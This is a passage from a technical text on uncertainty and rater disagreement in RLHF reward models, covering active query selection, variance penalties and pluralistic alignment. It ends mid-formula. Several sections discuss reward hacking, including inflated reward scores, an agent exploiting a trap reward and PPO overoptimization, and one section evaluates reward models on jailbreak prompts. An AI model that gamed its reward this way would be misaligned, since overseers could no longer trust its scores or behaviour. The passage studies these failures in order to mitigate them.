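Fang and colleagues propose adding labels that say whether a response is above each of two fixed quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. This amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. If a share $q_k$ of the labels place the response above threshold $k$, and $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{t_1-t_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,t_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people place response 1 above the lower threshold while 50% place it above the upper one. Then $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 0$, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 76% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1.4. Separating 84% from 76% by two standard errors would take about 100 labels for this one response, so in practice this method also relies on pooling information across similar responses.

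Fang and colleagues tested the method with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model reached 71.7% accuracy, the model with a mean and a variance reached 73.2%, and the models with anchors reached 78.4% to 82.1%. With 8 billion parameters and the HelpSteer2 dataset, the model without anchors reached 88.2% and those with anchors 87.6% to 88.8%. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward also improved best-of-N selection, as measured by a gold reward model.

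These labels came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models, not from people. Each response got a single score, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of all the scores. The estimated standard deviation may therefore partly measure how hard the scorer's grades are to predict rather than how much people disagree. The labels also transfer the scorer's knowledge to the model trained on them. The Skywork anchor baseline reached 93.1% on its own, and none of Fang and colleagues' comparison models received the extra labels. Giving the same labels to a Bradley-Terry model would show how much of the improvement comes from estimating the variance.

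*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses similar grades to train a model that predicts a probability for each level of quality. The model's calibration error on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2% with a training step that uses these grades. The test measured calibration on the same three grades, so it shows that the model predicts grades well but not that it can detect when a score rests on few ratings.

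### What repeated ratings add

Having more raters judge the same pair makes its win rate more precise, but it can't show which of the four explanations in the table is right, because all four predict 76%. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, the model still needed anchors to recover the standard deviations, even though each pair had several votes.

Repeated ratings of a single response on a numerical scale are more informative, because $r$ can be estimated from their average and $s$ from their spread. With $m$ ratings, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{m}$. After 25 ratings, this epistemic uncertainty has fallen to a fifth of $s$, while $s$ stays the same. A penalty on the standard error would then be small, but a penalty on $s$ would still lower the score of a response that divides people, however many of them rate it. The spread is harder to estimate than the average. Even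 with 25 ratings, the relative standard error of the variance is 29%.

Part of the spread comes from differences in how strictly people use the scale, which PEBS can correct if the data show who gave each rating. Another part comes from inconsistency, which developers can measure by having the same people repeat some of their ratings.

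## Choosing which responses to have rated next

Developers can also use uncertainty estimates to decide which responses to have rated next. This conflicts with pessimism when the same score determines both which responses people see and which ones they rate, because a response that ranks low for having few ratings then gets no more. Language models are prone to this loop because, as *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out, they can learn only from feedback on responses they generate.

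### An unlucky first vote

Suppose readers would approve of response A 90% of the time and response B 70% of the time. Each starts with one vote, and A's happens to be a down vote while B's is an up vote. This happens 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7). In each round, the system shows the response with the higher score, and one reader votes on it.

A lower bound or a posterior mean can serve as the score, but two other rules take account of what the system might learn. One ranks by an upper confidence bound (UCB), the estimate plus a margin. For a response with $k$ up votes out of $n$, when all responses together have $t$ votes, a common form is

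$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

The other rule, Thompson sampling, draws one random value from each response's posterior distribution and shows the response with the highest value. Each response therefore appears about as often as it is likely to be the best.

| Rule | A's first score | B's first score | When readers next see A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson lower bound, $z$ = 1.96 | 0 | 0.21 | Never |
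| Posterior mean, Beta(1,1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | Probably never (99%) |
| Upper bound | 0.83 | 1.83 | Round 6 |
| Thompson sampling | Random | Random | 17% chance in round 1, 75% by round 9 |

The last two rows assume that B's next votes are up, down, up, up, down, up, up and down. A's lower bound stays at 0 until A gets an up vote, and B's is always above 0, so choosing by the lower bound never selects A again. Choosing by the posterior mean selects A again only if B's average falls below a third. Choosing by the upper bound selects A again in round 6. If A's next five votes are all up, as they will be 59% of the time, A finishes round 10 with 5 up votes out of 6, against 4 out of 6 for B.

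The $\ln t$ in the formula slowly raises the bound of a response that nobody sees. With a fixed 95% Wilson upper bound, A's score would stay at 0.79, and A would not be rated again until B had about 73 votes. If B's true approval were 0.8, A would probably never be rated again.

Ranking by a lower bound or an average therefore corrects scores that are too high from lucky ratings more reliably than scores that are too low from unlucky ones. Reddit's comment ranking has the same weakness. A reward model reduces this problem because ratings of similar responses can raise A's score, but the same loop can affect a whole kind of response. For example, if the first few answers in verse happen to get low ratings, the system may stop producing verse.

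### The 2024 experiment with four agents

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, measured how many ratings a better choice of queries can save. They took prompts from the helpfulness part of HH in batches of 32. The language model Gemini Nano wrote the responses and was not updated. Four agents each chose two responses per prompt for a simulated rater to compare, then updated their reward models.

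| Agent | How it chooses the two responses |
|---|---|
| Passive | Takes two responses straight from the language model |
| Boltzmann | Draws two of 100 candidates at random, favoring high estimated rewards |
| Infomax | Takes the pair whose winner is most uncertain according to an ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | Picks a random ensemble member and takes its favorite, then repeats this until it gets a different response |

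The passive and Boltzmann agents had a single reward estimate. The other two agents used an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's embedding. Each network started from its own random weights, and training pulled it back toward them to keep the ten from becoming too alike. Larger ensembles brought little further improvement.

The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on HH, where it predicted 75.5% of people's choices about helpfulness. To test an agent, the researchers had its reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

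Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the passive agent's performance after 30,000 queries with only about a tenth as many. Boltzmann and infomax also needed more queries than double Thompson sampling to reach high win rates, though the paper shows their counts only as curves. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining estimates for responses that the ratings already gave good reason to reject.

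For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but at some point both the Boltzmann agent and the double Thompson agent predicted the opposite. The ensemble's interval still included the right answer, so the double Thompson agent kept testing both responses and corrected its prediction. The Boltzmann agent still had the order wrong after 40,000 queries.

Having raters rate the responses that look best also guards against reward hacking. If a response has an inflated score, a Thompson sampler soon sends it to a rater, who can expose the error. The passive agent learns from typical responses but must then pick the best of 100 responses, where inflated scores do the most damage.

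The simulation leaves out differences between people. Given the same query twice, the simulated rater repeats its choice 62% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this inconsistency mostly to differences between raters, reasoning that one person would rarely contradict themselves. But in the study of chatbots with memory, the ten people who repeated their comparisons made the same choice only 68% of the time. The simulator also computes every choice from a single reward, so it contains no minority with its own consistent taste.

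### Larger savings, and some failures

Several of the same researchers later trained the language model as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 simulated ratings, the Gemma model matched one trained offline on 200,000. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold reduction in the ratings needed at a scale of one million ratings, but this comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

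The tenfold saving has two sources. Frequent updates let raters judge the model's current responses, which helped considerably even with randomly chosen pairs. The system also picked, out of 16 candidates, the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most about the winner. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, instead of comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", it compared "positive" with "Neutral."

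This is infomax, the rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The paper doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that the language model now improves during training, so fewer of its candidates are clearly poor and infomax wastes fewer queries on them.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that both rules did worse than random selection for training a language model. The researchers collected responses from 30 language models, chose one pair per prompt and had another language model judge it. They then used each dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

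| How the pair was chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Highest draw against lowest draw | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling found good responses, but it often paired two good ones, and DPO learned little from such pairs. The last two rules pair a response that may be very good with one that may be very bad. By the Bayesian formula for a reward model's last layer, these pairs should be uninformative, because a comparison with a 95% favorite gets only a fifth of the weight of an even one. The table suggests that a pair can be good training data even if it does little to make reward estimates more precise. Pairs with a clear gap in quality also suit an automated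 judge, whose verdicts on close pairs may be mostly noise.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with DPO on their own fresh responses. Selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. But the method chose prompts with varied responses and pairs with a large estimated gap, without estimating epistemic uncertainty, so the result isn't evidence against ensembles. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In harmlessness tests with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, mostly because some runs collapsed, while active selection caused no loss.

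Evidence from human raters is scarcer and less encouraging. Zhou and Biyik used crowdworkers' comparisons of simulated robot movements, and none of their active methods beat its random counterpart. The large savings in ratings all come from experiments with simulated raters, which don't get tired or find close comparisons harder to understand.

### When optimism asks about the wrong pair

Many theoretical methods build optimism into training. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), or VPO, picks the reward function $r$ that maximizes

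$$\ell(r) + \alpha\,J^*(r)$$

where $\ell(r)$ measures how well $r$ explains the comparisons so far, and $J^*(r)$ is the value that the best policy would have if $r$ were correct. The second term favors reward functions under which some response would be excellent, so the policy tries that response. Subtracting the term instead gives pessimism for offline data. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gets a similar exploration bonus from a one-line change to DPO.

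*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) argues that such bonuses can lead to the wrong comparisons. Suppose response X has a reward of 1, and Y and Z have rewards of 0. VPO measures value relative to a fixed reference, here X. If no comparison has included X yet, Y and Z could each be much better than X, so the policy favors them. But VPO draws both responses from that policy, so raters mostly compare Y with Z, which reveals nothing about X.

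Li and Yan prove that in a case like this there is at least a 16% chance of losing half a point or more in every round, for up to

$$\tfrac12\,e^{\,r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, that is about 11,000 rounds. Optimism can therefore also leave the best response unrated when people rate pairs and the bonus ignores which pairs they will see.

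Comparing every new response with one from the reference policy helps only if that policy is reasonably good. If it is poor, the new response nearly always wins, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so new responses face better alternatives as training proceeds. Their guarantee avoids the exponential delay, but it covers only a fixed list of responses without shared features.

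Raters can also rank more than two responses at once. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, choose the set of responses with the highest average uncertainty. With $d$ features and $T$ rankings of $K$ responses each, the loss is at most about $d/\sqrt{TK}$, so ranking eight responses instead of two halves this bound. The bound doesn't account for rating time, though, and ranking eight long answers may take a person far more than four times as long as comparing two.

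Another way to stretch sparse feedback is to borrow from related comparisons, as in Wang, Sun and Li, in *Preference is More than Comparisons*. They compute upper and lower bounds on the chance that one option beats another, and let a related comparison count with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With $n$ direct comparisons, borrowing one related comparison narrows the interval only if

$$w > \sqrt{n(n+1)} - n$$

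This threshold is 0.41 for one direct comparison and approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. The interval is wider when the comparison is only weakly related. The weights come from similarity scores and from annotations by users or language models. If these scores or annotations overstate a similarity, as when English ratings count as evidence about Welsh answers, the system will stop requesting ratings too soon.

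### Planning the ratings in advance

Optimal design avoids the loop by choosing what to have rated before any ratings come in. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*, decide what share $\pi_i$ of the ratings each list of responses should get. For pairs whose features differ by $z_i$, the best shares maximize

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_i \pi_i\, z_i z_i^\top\Big)$$

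Maximizing the determinant also minimizes the largest uncertainty about any pair on the list. In the four-response bandit example, raters compared responses 2 and 3 only once, and a lucky win made the greedy policy choose wrongly forever. The two available comparisons differ in separate features, so the determinant is $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of ratings given to one of them. It is largest when each comparison gets half the ratings. With 50 comparisons of responses 2 and 3, response 2 has less than a 0.1% chance of winning at least half.

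The plan depends only on the features, so an unlucky rating can't change it, but it also keeps requesting ratings of responses already found to be bad. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reduces this waste by adapting the choice of pairs to the difficulty of the problem, and reports better reward models and best-of-N results than earlier methods.

### Optimistic with raters, cautious with users

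The usual way to reconcile these rules is to be optimistic when collecting ratings and pessimistic when deploying a system. A bad response takes a rater a minute or two and gives useful information, whereas in deployment it could reach thousands of people. In the earlier example, we would use an upper bound to choose which response raters see and a lower bound to choose which one users see. At the start, users would get B. After ten rounds, A's Wilson lower bound would be 0.44 and B's 0.30, so users would get A.

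Adding an uncertainty bonus when choosing responses works well if collection and deployment are separate and getting a response rated does no harm. But the bonus doesn't distinguish between a response that may be brilliant and one that may be dangerous. A response with little evidence about its safety can have a very high upper bound on helpfulness. It makes sense to apply a cautious safety test to the candidates first and to be optimistic only about the quality of those that pass. Even then, an AI agent's actions are riskier to rate than text, which raters can judge without anyone acting on it. If an agent deletes a file to find out whether people approve, the damage happens before anyone rates the deletion.

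Active selection is usually worthwhile because raters are expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid theirs $28 to $90 an hour. If a comparison takes three minutes, 180,000 fewer comparisons would save between about $250,000 and $810,000, which would pay for a lot of computation. The saving is smaller if uncertain pairs take longer to judge. Melikidze and colleagues needed as few as a sixth of the ratings, but they generated responses from 30 models for every prompt, so their method saves money mainly when ratings are the largest expense.

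When a system learns from its own users, collecting ratings can't be separated from answering people, because each experimental response is also somebody's answer. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that adaptive methods may explore too much at first and harm the user's experience. A pessimistic system avoids this but stops learning about responses that it never shows. Developers can limit the harm by experimenting on a small share of requests, or by showing two answers side by side, one with the highest lower bound on its estimated reward and one with the highest upper bound. Showing two answers always gives the user a well-supported one but doubles the reading. This approach resembles Li and Yan's pairing of the current policy with the previous one.

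### Unusual responses or minority raters

An uncertainty bonus leads a system to choose unusual responses, but only if the language model produces some. A response that the model gives once in a thousand samples will appear in only 1.6% of sets of 16 candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that when the candidates were ordinary samples, no training method could steer a model toward a chosen set of values. With deliberately varied candidates, fine-tuned models' win rates rose from close to chance to about 70–90%.

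A sampler that relies on a pooled reward model's uncertainty can also miss raters with unusual preferences. In the earlier example, 80 people prefer formal answers and 20 prefer casual ones. The pooled model soon predicts with high confidence that 80% of choices favor formal answers, so the members of its ensemble agree and the sampler moves on to other questions. By then it has collected many votes from the minority, but the model has not identified them as a group with different preferences. To direct more questions to these people, the sampler needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty about each person or group.

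*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common selection rules reach the people a model serves worst. A small language model predicted simulated people's choices from their profiles, and each rule selected 20% of these predictions to be replaced with the true choices. The score is 100% minus the average squared error of the resulting labels. These results are for simulated people from Africa.

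| Rule | Everyone | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No true choices | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Random | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| Model's own uncertainty | 86.8% | 81.8% |
| Disagreement among three larger models | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| Estimated error | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Collecting ratings where the model's predictions were uncertain helped people on average, but it helped the worst-served tenth no more than collecting ratings at random. In three other regions, its advantage over random collection for that group ranged from slightly below zero to 0.6 points. A model can be confidently wrong about people with uncommon preferences, in which case its uncertainty gives no reason to ask them for ratings.

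The last rule estimates the error by comparing the small model's prediction $\hat p$ with $\hat\mu$, the average prediction of the three larger models:

$$\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2$$

If the small model gives a choice a 95% chance and the larger models give it 30%, the estimated error is 0.63. If the small model gives it 50%, the estimated error is only 0.25, whatever the larger models predict. The rule therefore finds confident mistakes that an uncertainty rule would skip, but only if the larger models predict the group's preferences better. The larger models may make the same mistakes as the small one about real communities, and this test can't show whether they do because it uses synthetic preferences.

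Some methods choose the raters as well as the items. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) criticizes earlier work for ignoring the diversity of annotators and proposes selecting people who can best reveal the range of labels. Liu and colleagues use optimal design to choose conversations and raters jointly. If a method's measure of informativeness assumes one reward for everyone and treats dissent as unreliability, the method will send fewer questions to the people whose preferences it has failed to learn.

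## When raters disagree and more ratings will not settle it

Choosing questions well makes reward estimates more precise, but it doesn't resolve disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in two datasets with several raters per item and tested what reward models learn from these datasets.

### What raters disagree about

In MultiPref, four raters compare each pair of responses and either mark their preference as slight or significant or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They called a pair contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a significant preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref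 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement, so developers who use it train without many of these pairs.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

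| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

For example, one prompt was a request to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

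Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not error, but they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the raters. If two responses differ in length, length is always a plausible explanation for the disagreement, even when a rater clicked the wrong button. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in small panels of the kind common in RLHF, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't use them to screen raters in advance.

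### Contested pairs look settled to the reward model

In principle, a reward model trained on plentiful ratings should give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B. One model, trained to predict pooled HelpSteer2 scores, put the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when the pair was contested, 1.34 when raters felt strongly on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The model scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

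A second test measured how often a reward model gives a contested pair a smaller gap than a pair on which raters agree. Guessing would score 50%. Every ordinary reward model, including two large public ones, scored between 40% and 49%, so the size of the gap did not help identify contested pairs.

Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help, because it made the reward model less confident overall. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance of the favored response winning fell from 79% to 67% when raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% when they called a tie. This is understandable, because the model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people.

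Keeping the vote shares may still help against reward hacking. Fang and colleagues used PPO to train language models against reward models trained on MultiPref. The gold score fell quickly when the reward model was trained on majority labels, and held up better when it was trained on vote shares. In best-of-N sampling, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. They treated a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed thresholds supply the scale that plain comparisons leave undetermined. A pair is more likely to be contested when

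$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

is low. This measure ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and the model was as accurate as an ordinary one at predicting which response raters prefer. A model that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results beat guessing but are too weak to rely on for any single pair. Like plain comparisons, graded comparisons of a single pair also can't show which response causes the split, so they are a poor basis for penalizing one of them.

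More reasoning doesn't necessarily make models better at predicting disagreement among raters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared 60 setups on three tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Training models to reason toward checkable answers made them worse at predicting disagreement, while simple step-by-step reasoning made models trained with RLHF better at it.

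Automated judges have the same weakness as reward models. A language model acting as judge named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed pairs. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A benchmark that uses such a judge will penalize developers whose policy is to have the model refuse whenever some users think it should.

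### What a majority label leaves out

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined what classifiers learn from majority labels. It used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half the posts. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

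The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels and one from vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs.

| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence in wrong answers, hateful-or-offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
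| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. On a disputed post, at most two of the three raters chose that label, so some drop in accuracy is unavoidable and doesn't by itself show harm to a minority. The first model's confidence is more worrying. When raters disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 71%, though at most one of the three raters had chosen that answer. Averaging the separate outputs made the model less confident but also less accurate, perhaps because averaging pools the raters' views again.

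Raters had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In these disputes, two raters who chose different labels shared about as many highlighted words as two who chose the same label. This suggests that they noticed the same things but set different thresholds for applying a label. But with three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues can't separate lasting differences between raters from noise. They also didn't test a reward model.

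Pooling can even discard responses that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, formed in 1963. They had 20 Malaysians mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted two or more responses, so picking a single winner would discard at least one of them.

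That percentage mostly reflects how lenient the raters were. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Chua, Lee and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which could give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores. Their criticism of forced choices is stronger, because a rater who has to choose between two good responses must reject one, and the resulting label is the same as if that response had been bad.

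### Penalizing controversy or thin evidence

Some methods lower a response's score because its ratings vary, and others because it has few ratings. Both can seem cautious, but they can rank responses in opposite orders. Suppose 320 of 400 raters like response A, and all three raters of response B like it. If a like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0, ratings with a share $p$ of likes have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

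| Response | Share of likes | Standard deviation | Share minus standard deviation | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 320 of 400 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| B: 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| A after 32,000 of 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C: 80 of 400 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| D: 0 of 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the standard deviation ranks B first, while the Wilson bound ranks A first. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes disagreement among raters, so A's penalty stays at 0.40 however many people rate it. The Wilson bound penalizes a small number of ratings, so A's penalty almost disappears after 40,000 ratings.

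B's perfect record is weak evidence that readers agree about it. If 80% of all readers liked B, three raters would all like it 51% of the time. With so few ratings, luck can both raise the average and hide the disagreement, so subtracting the standard deviation gives little protection against the optimizer's curse.

If a system chooses responses by this score, the penalty on controversy will also make it pick a response that nobody likes over one that a minority likes. Response C, which a fifth of raters like, scores below D, which nobody likes. With yes-or-no ratings, the same is true of any response liked by some raters but fewer than half.

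### Discounting reward by rater variance

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, from April 2026, penalizes both kinds of spread at once. It divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a number that grows with the spread $\sigma_m$ among several models and the spread $\sigma_h$ among raters:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

The experiments use $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. In the simplest one, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid for up to 40 steps. It gets 10 points for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points per step. It also gets 4 points each time it enters a trap, although it isn't supposed to go there.

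| Method | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| No discount | 16.2 |
| Both spreads measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for rater spread only | 9 |
| Discount for model spread only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

On a larger grid with three traps, the full method reduced visits by 93.6%. Three standard methods that limit or penalize risky choices had no benefit there.

However, the agent apparently didn't learn the task. Its average true return on the small grid was −4.0, exactly the total penalty for 40 steps, which suggests that it usually ran out of time without reaching the goal. The paper gives the gap between the agent's observed and true returns as 3.2, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

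The three raters were simulated, and they disagreed at the trap because one was given five times as much noise in its ratings there as elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that discounting can help if raters disagree where the reward is misleading, but not that real raters disagree there. As with an ensemble, disagreement would not have revealed an error that all three raters shared.

In another test, on simulated walking robots, other methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. The paper counts the higher returns as exploits because a separate agent, trained to avoid jerky movements, scored about 108. By that standard, an agent can appear well behaved simply because its return is low.

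*SP^2DPO* (2026) suggests a similar factor, $1/(1+\lambda u)$, for training language models on preference pairs with disputed labels, but doesn't evaluate it thoroughly.

### When disagreement signals danger

Evidence from language models is stronger where disagreement points to a safety problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) used the HH dataset, in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. A detailed answer to a dangerous request tends to be judged more helpful but also more harmful. If the reward model's training data doesn't show which standard each rater used, the raters appear to disagree about the answer.

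Their reward models predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Scoring a response by the 1st percentile of that distribution favors responses that do well by both standards. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
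| Normal distribution, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probability for each reward level, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probability for each reward level, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version prefers the harmful answer about half as often as the ordinary model, but it is two points less accurate on helpfulness. The researchers only scored existing pairs of answers and didn't train a language model on these rewards. The conflict was also between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. Developers who know which instructions each rater followed can model helpfulness and harm separately instead of inferring danger from disagreement.

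The same paper describes a case in which a penalty on disagreement would do harm. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to each of the others. The average benefit is 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by how often they would win comparisons, which ignores how much each student gains or loses. A response that leaves out the grant would win 80% of the time. Ratings that recorded the size of each gain or loss would correct this, but subtracting their standard deviation of 4.4 would lower the score for mentioning the grant from 1.2 to −3.2, and the chatbot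 would again leave it out.

In content moderation, the most disputed cases aren't always the riskiest. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) treats the share $p$ of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment incurs a loss of 4 and removing a harmless one incurs a loss of 1. The expected loss is then $4p$ for leaving a comment up and $1-p$ for removing it. The decision is hardest at $p = 0.2$, where either choice has an expected loss of 0.8. Raters disagree more about an evenly split comment, but removing it has an expected loss of only 0.5. The standard deviation of the ratings doesn't reflect the unequal losses, because it is the same whether 20% or 80% of raters call a comment toxic.

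Yadav also tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 comments, comparing two signals for choosing which comments to send to a human moderator. The classifier's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most, and its average uncertainty on six narrower questions did better. But choosing comments by confidence reduced the harm from mistakes more.

### Does the penalty make answers bland?

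Outside safety, a penalty on disagreement can favor an answer that nobody minds over one that many people love. Suppose 60% of readers give a poem 5 points and 40% give it 1, while everyone gives a second poem 3 points. The first poem has the higher average, 3.4, but its standard deviation is 1.96. Subtracting just a quarter of the standard deviation lowers its score to 2.91, below the second poem's 3.

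*Diverging Preferences* gives this objection some indirect support. Raters disagreed mostly about length, formatting and other matters of style. Safety was a cause in 16% of the contested MultiPref pairs and none of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs. A penalty on rater variance would therefore mostly reflect differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people may prefer cautious answers on safety-critical subjects but dislike them in casual conversation, so a penalty of the same strength for every prompt is unlikely to suit both.

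Fang and colleagues' gains from ranking responses by a low quantile suggest the opposite, but they measured those gains with a reward model that gives each response a single score for everyone. That score can't show whether people with unusual tastes found the chosen answers less interesting. The small loss of helpfulness accuracy in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, since an answer can be both helpful and bland.

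Bland answers can have other causes. Chua and colleagues asked three language models for responses that agreed, disagreed or took a balanced position. On sensitive prompts, the responses sometimes converged on safe or hedged positions, even though the study applied no penalty for disagreement. To measure what the penalty adds, developers would have to train two language models on the same ratings, one with the penalty and one without, and have people with different tastes compare their answers.

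## Optimizing for the worst-off group of raters

A penalty on disagreement lowers the score of a divisive answer regardless of who dislikes it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead learn a separate reward for each group of raters and train the language model to raise the lowest one. They take the idea from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges a decision by its effect on whoever is worst off.

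### A reward for each group

If $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$, the method looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

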